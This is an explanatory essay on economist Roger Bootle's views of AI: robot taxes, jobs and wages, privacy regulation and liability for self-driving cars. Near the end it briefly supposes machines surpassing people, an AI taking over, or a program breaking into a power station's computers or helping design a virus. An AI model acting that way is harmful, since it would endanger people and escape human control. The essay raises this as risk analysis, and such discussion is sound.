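# Roger Bootle on robot taxes, AI regulation and the role of government

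## Who is Roger Bootle, and what view of AI does his policy advice rest on?

Roger Bootle (born 1952) is a British economist, the founder of the consultancy Capital Economics and a columnist for *The Daily Telegraph*. His 2019 book *The AI Economy* discusses how robots and artificial intelligence will affect work and incomes, and how governments should respond. He opposes robot taxes, meaning any levy on machines or software that do work people used to do. He also opposes bans, and is wary of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone regardless of income or work. But he wants stronger government powers in some areas, above all to protect privacy. Most of this advice follows from his forecast that AI will make people richer, as earlier machines did, and that there will still be plenty of jobs.

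### Career

Bootle studied at Oxford and then lectured in economics there, at St Anne's College. In *Capitalism vs. taking the long-term view* (2020), a podcast from Speakers Associates, a speakers' bureau that represents him, he recalled deciding at 25 that he knew nothing about the world. He left to become a trainee at Citibank, but dealing did not suit him either. He went back to economics, first at the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' lobby, and then in the City of London, where he rose to group chief economist of HSBC.

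In the 1990s Bootle sat on the Chancellor's panel of independent economic advisers, known as the "wise men". He founded Capital Economics in 1999, and in 2012 he and a team from the firm won the £250,000 Wolfson Economics Prize for a plan for countries leaving the euro. Interviewers often still call him the firm's chairman, but *Roger Bootle*, his profile on the Capital Economics website, lists him as Senior Independent Advisor and Non-Executive Director.

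Bootle made his most famous forecast in October 1990, when he predicted a long spell of low inflation in Europe and North America. It became a best-selling book, *The Death of Inflation* (1996). He credits economic history for the forecast. His younger colleagues used data that went back 10 to 25 years and thought constant inflation was normal, while he knew that prices had sometimes fallen before the war. He also draws on economic history in his view of AI, but there he concludes that a familiar pattern will hold, whereas in 1990 he concluded that one was about to break.

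### The book

*The AI Economy* was published in hardback on 5 September 2019 and in paperback on 15 October 2020. Part I, "Man and machines: past, present, and future", covers economic history, whether this time could be different, and the outlook for employment, growth and inflation. Part II, "Jobs, leisure, and incomes", covers working hours, the jobs of the future, and winners and losers.

Bootle gives his policy advice in Part III, "What is to be done?", which starts on page 193. Chapter 7, "Encourage it, or tax and regulate it?", covers robot taxes and regulation. Chapter 8 is "How the young should be educated", and chapter 9, "Ensuring prosperity for all", covers income support. An epilogue is about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control.

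### Two hundred years of machines

In *The AI Economy*, Bootle calls the Industrial Revolution the yardstick for judging robots and AI. He uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output per head, and warns that the early ones are "pretty dodgy". On those estimates, output per head doubled between the year 0 and 1800, growing about 0.04 percent a year. It grew a little over 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century, to almost three and a half times its 1800 level, and over 2 percent a year in the twentieth, to more than thirty times its 1800 level.

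In the 2020 podcast, Bootle argued that machines have made workers, skills and whole activities redundant for 200 years, but new jobs have replaced the old ones, total employment has grown and living standards have risen. He said anyone who expects AI to cause technological unemployment (a lasting loss of work, because machines do it more cheaply and no new jobs replace it) therefore has to explain "why is this different this time?" He allowed that the pessimists may be right, but complained that they had not made their case through economic history. Bootle (2019), in *Don't Fear the Robots*, a magazine article from that July, also wrote that people took part of the past gains as leisure. He expects three-day weekends to become normal.

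The IMF (2025) shares Bootle's view that new technology has not permanently raised unemployment. It observed in its magazine that if each wave of technology had done so, only a small and shrinking share of people would still have work. But the number of jobs is a narrow test of how technology affects workers. Daniel Susskind (2025), a professor at Gresham College in London, argued in a lecture that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were wrong to fear mass unemployment but had real grievances because the machines made the work itself worse.

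Bootle concedes something similar. He writes that decades passed before the Industrial Revolution raised living standards for ordinary people. He also asks why much earlier breakthroughs, such as farming, did so little for income per head, and offers four possible reasons:

- The changes stretched over thousands of years, so the gain in any one year was tiny.
- Workers whom farming released had almost no other productive work to go to, and became temple attendants, pyramid builders and domestic servants.
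- Ancient societies saved too little to build the tools that new methods needed.
- Population grew and absorbed the gains.

All four, he says, bear on robots and AI. The point about released workers matters most for his own argument, because it means that replacement jobs are not guaranteed and appear only when there is something else worth paying people to do. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, describes the same condition in modern terms. Machines substitute for people at some tasks and raise the demand for people at others, and the balance between these effects determines whether demand for human work rises or falls. That balance has favoured workers for two centuries. Bootle and the pessimists disagree about whether it still will once machines can take on the new tasks as well.

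Bootle warns pessimists with the example of Thomas Malthus, the clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population would always outrun food. Anyone as gloomy as that, Bootle writes, "had better be right". But the example also counts against Bootle, because Malthus went wrong by expecting an old pattern to continue just as it was ending. Malthus had described the past fairly well. By Bootle's own figures, world output grew by about 0.5 percent a year in the eighteenth century, and population growth cancelled nearly all of it. A 200-year record is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who predict a break, but it is much weaker as evidence that no break is coming.

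### If machines were better at everything

Bootle has a standard economist's reply to the possibility that AI will become better than people at every task. It depends on a distinction that goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. Someone has an *absolute advantage* in a task if they are better at it than their rival. They have a *comparative advantage* if, compared with the rival, they are less bad at that task than at others, and this can make trade worthwhile even for someone who is worse at everything.

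Take an invented firm with one AI system, one clerk and two kinds of work.

| | Reports per hour | Calls per hour | Reports given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Clerk | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI system has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But it could produce half a report in the time it takes to handle a call, while the clerk could produce only a tenth of one, so the clerk has a comparative advantage in calls. If the firm moves the clerk from reports to calls for an hour, it gains ten calls and loses one report. The AI system can then handle ten fewer calls, which frees a quarter of an hour, enough for five reports. The firm handles as many calls as before and produces four more reports, so it benefits from keeping the clerk busy.

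The clerk's work may not pay much, though. An hour of it is worth at most the quarter-hour of machine time it frees. If machine time costs £40 an hour, the firm will pay the clerk no more than £10 an hour. If machine time falls to £4, the most the firm will pay falls to £1. That £1 will buy as many machine-written reports as the £10 did, since they have become cheaper too, but only a tenth as much food or housing if those prices haven't changed.

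Bootle acknowledges this in a passage of the book that Calum Chace quotes in *A Brexiteer among the bots*, his 2019 review for Forbes. Chace thinks it complacent to dismiss technological unemployment. Bootle writes that people will always have some comparative advantage unless robots can "produce and reproduce themselves costlessly". But he admits that people's pay "might be appallingly low", so low that the state would have to intervene in a major way.

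The cost of computing has already fallen far enough to make that a practical concern. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay that is hopeful about human work, cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It also cites a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo, in which wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills. The essay argues that computing will stay scarce because chips are nearing atomic limits and demand grows as prices drop. But it also estimates that chip density could rise a further 140-fold. If costs fell in proportion, the clerk's £10 would become about 7 pence.

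### What people do better

So comparative advantage alone cannot justify Bootle's optimism, and he does not rely only on it. He thinks the low-pay outcome is a long way off and will probably never arrive, because people hold an absolute advantage in many areas. In the passage Chace quotes, he lists manual dexterity, emotional intelligence, creativity, flexibility and, most important to him, humanity. These claims differ in kind, and some are much safer than others.

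Bootle's argument about dexterity applies to current robots. In 2019 he called their dexterity extremely poor and said it was not improving much. In *The Economist Roger Bootle*, an undated magazine piece from after the pandemic, he said robots cannot plump a cushion or tie a shoelace, but granted that such failings could in theory be temporary.

He goes further on creativity and flexibility, saying that AI will never match the human mind because the mind is more than a powerful computer. Even if he is right about the mind, his conclusion about jobs does not follow. Employers pay for the report or the design, so a machine that can produce it competes with the worker even if it works very differently from a human mind. Econlib already lists clear writing, summarizing long documents and quick coding among the tasks where language models compete directly with people.

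"Humanity" holds up best, because it depends on what customers want and would still apply however much the machines improved. Bootle gives the example of surgery, where he says nobody will accept a robotic voice telling them that their leg has to be amputated. Radiology gives him some support. Econlib cites research from 2024 in which algorithms surpassed radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but points out that a radiologist still has to talk to the patient and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. It is unclear from this argument how many such jobs there will be and what they will pay. Bootle expects machines to replace many clerical and administrative workers.

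### From the forecast to the policy

According to the Society of Professional Economists' review, *The AI Economy*, Bootle leans to the view that AI is one more phase of the industrial revolutions. If so, a government that slows AI down gives up income to prevent a loss of work that history gives little reason to expect. Even a small reduction in growth compounds, so an economy that grows by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 14 percent poorer after thirty years. On this reasoning, advocates of a tax or a ban must show a harm large enough to justify such a loss. Bootle does not think they can, and in the podcast he called such measures "profoundly misguided".

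Bootle can ask the state to act on privacy without giving up his premise, because two centuries of rising incomes are a reason to be calm about jobs but not about surveillance.

Bootle's views on how much AI will matter are in tension. In the post-pandemic piece he expected it to raise productivity massively over time. In Finito World's undated *Roger Bootle on AI, interviews and why he prefers interviewing in person*, he wrote that AI will change people's lives far less than enthusiasts claim, because people will always crave human contact. Both can be true if AI resembles electricity, with large effects over decades and people still needed everywhere. But his advice assumes both that AI's gains will be large enough to make slowing it a mistake and that the machines will stay limited enough for people to still have work. If the machines don't stay limited, his own remark about appallingly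 low pay would support a much more active state than he recommends.

### Economists and "techies"

Bootle said in the podcast that he had not known much about AI, and that he started reading about it because businesses and conference audiences kept worrying about it. He found that almost everyone who had written on the subject was a "techie" who knew no economics, and later said they had their economics "upside down". He also suspects that many people simply like to believe in disasters, though that would not show whether their fears about AI are justified.

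Bootle has a point about the economics. Economists have studied for two centuries whether displaced workers find other jobs, and what happens to wages and prices when they do, while engineers often skip these questions. But his forecast also depends on what machines will be able to do in ten years, and his training gives him no special authority on that.

### What he has said since 2019

Bootle's dated statements show no change of mind. He made the same case in the July 2019 article, the book that September, the January 2020 podcast and, during the pandemic, another podcast, Ricochet's *Roger Bootle The AI Economy*. In the undated piece that followed, he conceded some progress on particular skills: translation apps had gone from useless to "not bad", and basic accounting and legal work were within reach of machines. In July 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT appeared, Bootle (2024) still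 held in *AI Can't Cope with Fuzzy Logic* that people had exaggerated AI's impact in a range of ways, and he called the human side of mentoring irreplaceable. No *Telegraph* column of his on AI from 2023 to 2026 is openly readable, so these sources would miss a change of view that he announced only there.

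## Why does Bootle oppose a tax on robots?

Bootle opposes a robot tax because he is optimistic about jobs and incomes, but he has explained his reasoning only briefly in public. Other economists have made most of the detailed arguments against a robot tax, and a few have worked out conditions under which a small one would do some good.

### Gates's 2017 proposal

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the idea famous in a February 2017 Quartz interview headlined *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes*. He gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays tax on that income. If a robot takes over, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". Morris (2017) reported in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* that the robot's owner or maker would pay. The money would help retrain factory workers, drivers and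 cashiers for health care, education and other fields that still need people.

Gates wanted a robot tax to discourage automation, though governments usually regret that taxes discourage the things they fall on. He expected automation to displace workers much faster over the next 20 years than it had in the twentieth century, too fast for markets to handle alone, and he thought slowing it somewhat would give people more time to adjust. He also worried that a frightened public would turn against automation altogether, and he preferred a tax to "just banning some elements of it".

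Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, had already raised the idea of a robot tax in a draft report to the Parliament in May 2016, but the Parliament dropped the tax in the same week that Gates's interview came out. In Project Syndicate's *Robotization Without Taxation?* (2017), Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a moderate robot tax, even a temporary one, a natural part of any policy to address rising inequality.

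### What Bootle has said

Bootle's clearest statement in his own words is still his "profoundly misguided" remark, from the January 2020 podcast with Speakers Associates. Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, had used the same two words about Gates three years earlier. Bootle said that AI has some real downsides and only government can deal with them, but the danger is that the state overreacts, "clunks down with an iron fist" and loses the benefits too. He treated bans and taxes as two forms of the same mistake, whereas Gates had proposed the tax as a way to avoid bans.

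Bootle discusses robot taxes at greater length in Chapter 7 of *The AI Economy*. According to Aibrary's summary of the book, he answers Gates directly, arguing that a robot tax would be a tax on progress that punishes efficiency and makes a country less competitive. The summary is unsigned and looks machine-written, so it is weak evidence for his exact reasoning, but the point about efficiency matches what he has said himself about machines and living standards.

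### The objections, and who made them

Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, gave Gates the fullest reply. He began by arguing that robots are hard to define. He saw no logic in singling them out when airport kiosks print boarding passes, word processors speed up paperwork, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He also doubted that experts could distinguish machines that replace labour from machines that make it more useful, or that the US tax authority could apply the distinction even if experts could draw it.

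Chatbots make this harder, because a law firm might use one subscription to replace one paralegal and make another twice as productive. Gates's formula also requires someone to identify the worker the machine replaced, which is possible on the day of a layoff but close to meaningless five years later. The US congressman Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, wants an AI tax to target companies that stand to make billions by laying people off. But a tax triggered by layoffs would favour a new company that never hired anyone over an older rival that still employs people.

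One solution is to tax all capital alike. Izabella Kaminska, then at the *Financial Times*, thought Gates was really proposing this. According to Bruegel's *Taxing robots* (2017), a round-up of reactions, she saw a robot tax as just a call for higher corporation tax or a wealth tax, and thought Gates had forgotten the usual arguments against those.

Summers had three further objections:

- Innovation often brings better products as well as cheaper ones, such as safer cars and more precise surgery. Competitors copy it, so the innovator captures only a small part of the benefit. That makes the case for a subsidy as good as the case for a tax.
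- A tax shrinks the total to be shared. Suppose 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax stops them from building the robots, when the country could have had the extra output and used some of it to protect the displaced workers.
- Production can move abroad, so a tax on technology at home may not save any jobs there.

Robert Seamans of New York University added that robots sometimes complement workers, in which case taxing robots also reduces hiring and wage growth. In *Robot tax would damage UK investment & protect just 15 per cent*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, the institute's Len Shackleton questioned whether there was a problem to solve, because he saw little evidence that jobs were disappearing faster than the economy could create new ones.

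Bootle clearly shares the objection about lost output, and he agrees with Shackleton about jobs. If the Aibrary summary is right, he also shares a version of the objection about production moving abroad. The arguments about definitions and subsidising innovation are Summers's, and Bootle didn't address them in the podcast.

A person can agree with Bootle about the tax without sharing his forecast for work. Summers was much gloomier than Bootle is. He thought Gates was right about how serious the problem was, and wanted wage subsidies, infrastructure spending and possibly public jobs. Bloomberg's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), an April editorial, is gloomier still. It accepts that many jobs will disappear entirely but still rejects new taxes on AI.

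The objections differ in strength. Defining a robot is hard, but tax authorities already decide every year which equipment qualifies for investment allowances. South Korea used this approach in 2017, when it cut tax breaks for firms that invest in automation. In *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, the centre-left group Progress calls this the world's first robot tax, although it is a smaller subsidy. Few governments have done even that, according to *Robot Taxation* (2024), a book on how to design such taxes.

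The threat of relocation depends on what the machine does. A carmaker can move its plant abroad and ship the cars back, but a supermarket can't move its checkouts abroad. Christie (2021), in *Do robots dream of paying taxes?*, also denies that asking producers to help with the costs of social change stifles innovation, provided that smaller and more innovative firms can get waivers, but each waiver needs its own definition.

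### Does the tax system already favour machines?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes robot taxes, but in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) it sets out the arguments for them. Supporters say that government revenue will fall if few people work, and that inequality will grow if less of national income goes to labour. They also say that a robot tax would make the economy more efficient, because governments already tax labour. This last claim directly challenges Bootle, since efficiency is also his concern.

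Suppose a large British firm pays a worker £40,000 a year. Employer National Insurance, the main British payroll tax, has been 15 percent of pay above £5,000 since April 2025, so it adds £5,250 and brings the firm's total cost to £45,250. If a machine could do the same job for £43,000 a year, the firm would buy it, but without the payroll tax it would keep the worker.

The table compares three changes in policy, and adds a cheaper machine that costs £38,000.

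| Policy | Worker | Dearer machine | Cheaper machine | Which machines beat the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax, no levy | £45,250 | £43,000 | £38,000 | Both |
| Payroll tax and a £5,250 levy on machines | £45,250 | £48,250 | £43,250 | Only the cheaper one |
| No payroll tax, no levy | £40,000 | £43,000 | £38,000 | Only the cheaper one |
| Payroll tax and an £8,000 levy on machines | £45,250 | £51,000 | £46,000 | Neither |

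A levy of £5,250 removes the tax advantage of machines, and so does abolishing the payroll tax. An £8,000 levy is too high, because it makes a machine that does the job for £2,000 less than the worker's wage more expensive than the worker. The margin for error is small. In England someone on £40,000 pays about £5,490 in income tax and £2,190 in employee National Insurance. Gates's levy would be close to neutral if it matched only the income tax, but if it matched both, the cheaper machine would cost about £45,680, slightly more than the worker.

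Corporation tax doesn't change the comparison. The firm deducts wages and National Insurance from its taxable profit. Under the British rule known as full expensing, it also deducts the whole cost of most new machinery in the year of purchase. With a tax rate of 25 percent, every figure in the table falls by a quarter after tax and the ranking stays the same. (A firm that borrows to buy the machine can usually deduct the interest as well, which does give machines an extra advantage.)

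This reasoning treats the £40,000 wage as the true cost of using the worker's time, but the true cost depends on what the worker would do next. Suppose they take another job at the same pay. The new employer also spends £45,250 on them and presumably gets at least that much output in return. The country has then spent £43,000 on a machine to free up £45,250 worth of work, so the payroll tax did no harm and the levy would have blocked a good purchase. If the worker never works again, the country has spent £43,000 to produce what an idle person could have produced, and even the £38,000 machine may be a waste.

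So the efficiency argument for a robot tax is strong only if many displaced workers stay out of work. Bootle concludes from economic history that they won't, and if he is right, he is also right to reject this argument.

### The case for a small or temporary tax

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a formal counterpart to Summers's argument about shrinking the total. They showed that, under fairly strong assumptions, a government should tax what people earn and consume, but not the inputs that firms use in production, such as robots. One assumption is that the government can tax different kinds of labour at different rates. In practice, tax authorities see people's incomes but mostly ignore their occupations, so they can't easily compensate the people whom robots hurt.

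Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles built a model around that limitation and summarized it in a column for VoxEU. In the model, robots can replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose an occupation when young and can't switch later. A robot tax narrows the wage gap by raising demand for routine workers. The income tax can also narrow the gap, but it discourages work more than a robot tax does. They conclude that the government should tax robots until the existing routine workers retire. The best rate then falls to zero, because younger people have by that time chosen other occupations.

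In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that such a tax should be between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They based this on evidence of how industrial robots had affected American wages at different income levels. They also showed that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

These results answer Summers's theoretical objection but give very little practical support to Gates's proposal. Even a 3.7 percent tax would add only about £1,600 to the cost of the £43,000 machine, and the firm would still buy it. A tax that small cannot match the taxes on a worker or visibly slow automation, as Gates wanted it to. The wage evidence also comes from factory robots before 2010. Language models compete with different workers, and the right tax rate for them could be higher or lower.

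### Gates tries again

Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay, this time proposing to tax AI tokens as well as robots. Tokens are the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure and bill for the use of their models. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes his main complaint that employers pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually write off a robot right away. Gates is right about the payroll tax, but the write-off matters less than he suggests because employers deduct wages too.

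Tokens solve part of the definition problem, because AI companies already count them, but they are a poor measure of lost work. A student who asks for a long essay on the Tudors may use more tokens than an insurer whose system rejects a claim that a clerk would once have read, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no token bill. Gates also wants to exempt the "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as cheaper medicine and education. Someone would then have to decide whether a hospital that automates its reception desk is making medicine cheaper or replacing a receptionist, and Summers doubted that anyone could draw that kind of line.

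Gates accepts that the tax would be inefficient, but he argues that so much innovation is on the way that society can afford "a little inefficiency" if it keeps people in work. He also thinks critics ignore what work means to people beyond the pay. Bootle's objection about lost output doesn't refute this, because Gates already accepts that loss. Bootle would have to show that the loss is too large, or that other ways of keeping people in work would lose less output. The payroll-tax example suggests that such ways exist, since cutting employer National Insurance saves the same job as the £5,250 levy without raising the price of machines.

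### If wages stop paying for the state

A payroll tax cut would reduce government revenue, though, and AI may reduce it too. Income tax and National Insurance supply almost half of UK government revenue, according to Progress. In the invented example, the worker and the firm together pay about £12,900 a year in tax on the job. If the firm buys the £43,000 machine, its profit rises by £2,250, and it pays about £560 in corporation tax on that increase. The Treasury would also collect some tax from whoever builds and runs the machine, if they are in Britain. If the worker finds a similar job, the Treasury loses nothing, but otherwise it loses a lot of revenue and may have to pay the worker benefits as well.

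Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) built their case in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* around this point, writing that firms avoid tax by eliminating employees and that the US government could lose trillions of dollars a year. In his later book *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott put the potential loss at hundreds of billions, which shows how rough these estimates are. He prefers there to cut taxes on workers and raise them on companies and capital in general. This would not require defining a robot, but Kaminska's point applies, since it would raise all the ordinary objections to taxing capital.

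Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also expect the main burden of taxation to move away from labour. They would tax AI services that people consume, such as a household's subscription to an AI tutor, but not AI that firms use to produce other things, such as software that schedules a factory's deliveries. Such a tax raises money without affecting whether a firm chooses a worker or a machine. It is also harder to avoid by moving abroad, because the government can charge it where the customer lives. In the longer term, they think it may become desirable to tax the resources that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) accumulates.

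In Britain, the political scientist Ben Ansell has been asking how to pay for public services if AI erodes the tax base. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, Ansell (2026) recalls that newspapers attacked his discussion paper over a small extra charge on wealthy pensioners who still work, and ignored the part about AI.

A robot tax is an awkward answer to this problem because Gates wants it both to deter machines and to raise money, and the more machines it deters, the less it collects. The £8,000 levy in the example would raise nothing from either machine, although it would keep the worker's taxes coming in.

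### How much of the objection survives

Bootle's objection is convincing against the proposals he was answering. A levy that matches the taxes on a worker can easily block machines that are worth having, and a ban is worse because it blocks them however cheap they are. But his phrase "profoundly misguided" is too strong for a temporary tax of 1 to 4 percent. The expected gain from such a tax is small and collecting it would use up some of that gain, so a fairer complaint would be that the tax is hardly worth collecting.

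Bootle's argument is most vulnerable on revenue. His forecast implies that people will keep earning and therefore keep paying income tax and National Insurance, which would leave no lost revenue to replace. If that is wrong, he can still reject a robot tax, but he will have to support another new or higher tax. The leading candidates are taxes on capital and consumption, and both would be unpopular with many people who now agree with him.

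## What would Bootle regulate, and who should pay when a machine does harm?

Bootle rejects robot taxes but wants the state to intervene in AI. In the 2020 Speakers Associates podcast, he called the danger to privacy "a very major threat" and said that only government can deal with it. He thought the subject pointed towards "beefed up government powers in a variety of ways", because nobody can expect private companies to police themselves. He also warned that a state with a good reason to act often goes too far.

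### Privacy

Bootle did not explain in the podcast why companies can't police themselves, but one economic reason is that competition, which normally protects customers, can reward companies for treating them worse when customers don't find out. Suppose a shop films its customers, identifies their faces with AI and sells the records to insurers. Most customers never find out, so they don't respond by shopping elsewhere. A rival that refuses to sell its records gives up the income without gaining customers.

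British privacy law already deals with harms of this kind. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, the regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers paper filing systems as well as AI models. The EU law it came from had applied for about 20 months when Bootle spoke, so he presumably wanted something stronger. He didn't say which powers he would add. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened one of the rules, giving companies more freedom to let machines alone make important decisions about people.

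A weakness of Bootle's remedy is that governments also watch people. He said one can't expect the communist regime in China to care much about privacy, whereas for Western societies it is "the very stuff of what we are". But Western police forces use facial recognition too, and a ministry with new powers over company data may be tempted to use that data for its own purposes. Bootle warned that the state might go too far and suppress useful technology, but he did not mention state surveillance, which is at least as serious a risk if privacy is the reason for the new powers.

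### The test behind his view

Bootle implies, without stating it as a rule, that the state should act against specific harms that markets will not correct, but should not restrain the technology itself. Loss of privacy would justify state action under this rule, but job losses would not, because he expects new jobs to replace the old ones.

He reasoned the same way about pollution later in the podcast. He said he still believes in the profit motive and is wary of companies that pursue the welfare of "stakeholders" in general. He would rather make prices reflect the wider costs to society, so that companies seeking profit have a reason to pollute less. He also thought protesters after the financial crisis were right to complain that most of the people who helped cause it had escaped punishment. In both cases he wanted those who cause harm to bear the consequences, though he was talking about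 energy companies and bankers, not AI.

Williamson (2020), in *Ethics for AI*, argued more explicitly for a similar approach. He compared AI-specific rules with ordinary policies to correct market failures, such as costs that fall on outsiders or facts hidden from buyers, and found it unclear why AI as such should need new rules. Bootle, however, thinks AI will require more government power.

The chapter of *The AI Economy* on regulation is not openly available, and none of Bootle's open interviews and articles gives his position on liability, cybercrime or the power of large technology companies. The test gives some idea of where he might stand. Action on cybercrime passes easily, because a company with weak security exposes customers and suppliers who had no say in the matter. For large technology companies, much depends on the harm. A rule that stops a dominant company from shutting rivals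 out of its app store targets specific conduct, whereas a general cap on how big an AI company may grow would be closer to the taxes and bans he dislikes.

### One crash, four possible payers

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is an obvious tool for someone who wants prices to reflect costs. It makes harm expensive for the people responsible and lets them work out how to prevent it. With ordinary cars, the driver is usually responsible. In a speech published by the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2023), the judge Sir Marcus Smith called the rules for human drivers relatively easy to understand. A driver who carelessly injures someone is liable, and their insurer pays. English law has required this insurance since 1930.

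Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at dusk because its software mistakes her for a shadow, and her injuries cost £200,000. If the 100,000 cars of this model have 20 such crashes a year, the yearly harm is £4 million, or £40 per car. By spending £2 million a year on better detection, the software maker could prevent 15 of the crashes and £3 million of harm, so the spending is worthwhile. Whether the maker spends the money depends on who has to pay for the crashes.

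| Who pays | What they have reason to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Buy a safer model, install updates | Owners can't rewrite the software |
| Insurer | Charge more to insure models that crash more | The software maker loses little unless the insurer can reclaim the money |
| Manufacturer | Fit better sensors, demand better software | Owners may neglect tyres and updates |
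| Software maker | Improve detection | A small company may be unable to pay |

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if everyone could bargain at no cost, the worthwhile precaution would happen under any of these rules. The owners would jointly pay the software maker £2 million to save themselves £3 million. In practice, 100,000 owners won't do that. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi therefore proposed putting the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Here that is the software maker, but it would be the owner if the owner had ignored a safety update for six months.

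The cyclist, in hospital, has no way to know which of these happened. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *The Road Ahead* (2020) raised a version of this problem, asking whether a crash is entirely the AI's fault if the car also monitors its own roadworthiness. It also asked whether compulsory insurance would lapse once cars drive themselves.

### Current law in Britain and the EU

Parliament had already answered the insurance question in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer, the software maker or anyone else responsible. It can also claim from the owner, if the policy allows, when the owner altered the software without permission or skipped an update they knew, or should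 have known, was critical for safety.

This solves the cyclist's problem, but it may not give the software maker enough reason to prevent crashes. Suppose insurers recover the money in only half of the crashes, because proving a software defect in court can cost more than the £200,000 at stake. Better detection would then save the software maker £1.5 million a year instead of £3 million but still cost £2 million, so the company would have no financial reason to pay for it.

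The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds controls that apply before any crash. A car needs government authorisation to drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Since 1971, English courts have likewise held even learners to the standard of a competent driver.

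The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. This fits Bootle's complaint that executive pay under modern capitalism rewards managers for pushing up the share price in the short term. A manager paid this way may have collected the bonus and left long before the first injury claim, so the threat of damages against the company may not worry them much. The government expects the full Act to take effect in the second half of 2027, and planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

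The EU has focused on the companies that make the product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the crash happened in Lyon, the cyclist could sue the carmaker or the software maker. She would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if one was likely and the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

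Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise from their updates, or from their failure to supply safety updates. But they can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence. The defence could matter a lot for AI, whose makers often can't predict how it will behave. A car sold in 2025 stays under the old 1985 directive even if it crashes in 2027. The new directive doesn't bind Great Britain, where it is still unsettled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product.

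All these laws target a specific harm, so they fit Bootle's implied test. But the 2024 Act requires permission in advance, so someone who accepts it for cars can't object to regulation of other AI merely because it applies before any harm occurs.

### His doubts about driverless cars

Bootle may not have thought these laws urgent. According to Chace, Bootle described driverless cars in the book as a bubble that was about to burst and take much of the car industry with it. In his July 2019 article, Bootle named cab drivers among the workers whom "ultras" expect machines to replace, but wrote that he didn't believe it.

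Bootle was partly right about the driverless-car bubble. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. But the car industry survived, and the technology kept improving. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It also reported about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Chace, who called Bootle's account "highly contentious" in 2019, has proved closer to the truth.

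Bootle's doubts about the pace of job losses have proved more accurate than his doubts about driverless cars. Cab drivers have not disappeared. Uber handled about 3.5 billion rides and deliveries in the third quarter of 2025, nearly all with human drivers. In his post-pandemic magazine piece, Bootle said he chuckles at automatic passport machines in airports because people have to step in when they fail. Robotaxis still need some human help too, since remote staff advise cars that get stuck.

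### Machines that surpass people

Bootle ends the book with the possibility that machines become more capable than people and develop without them. According to the reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists, Bootle is worried about this, and the economic consequences would probably be bleak. But he thinks it is not inevitable, and would take so long that nuclear war, climate change or even an asteroid is much more likely to destroy humanity first. The reviewer also says Bootle expects people to remain distinct from machines because people feel as well as think.

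Bootle seems to have had mixed views of the people who take the danger seriously. Chace says Bootle blamed the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, among others, for "fetid speculation" about AI. But a Goodreads review quotes Bootle as writing of both men that "I am hardly in a position to disparage them".

His reasons for calm are not very strong. Even if the mind is more than a computer, as he believes, a program doesn't need instinct or feelings to break into a power station's computers or help someone design a virus.

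The comparison with an asteroid is also odd. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. If Bootle meant the comparison literally, he would have to be almost certain that AI won't take over in that time, which is a much stronger claim than saying a takeover isn't inevitable. Several heads of leading AI companies now expect machines to match people in every area within years.

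### Harm that nobody can undo

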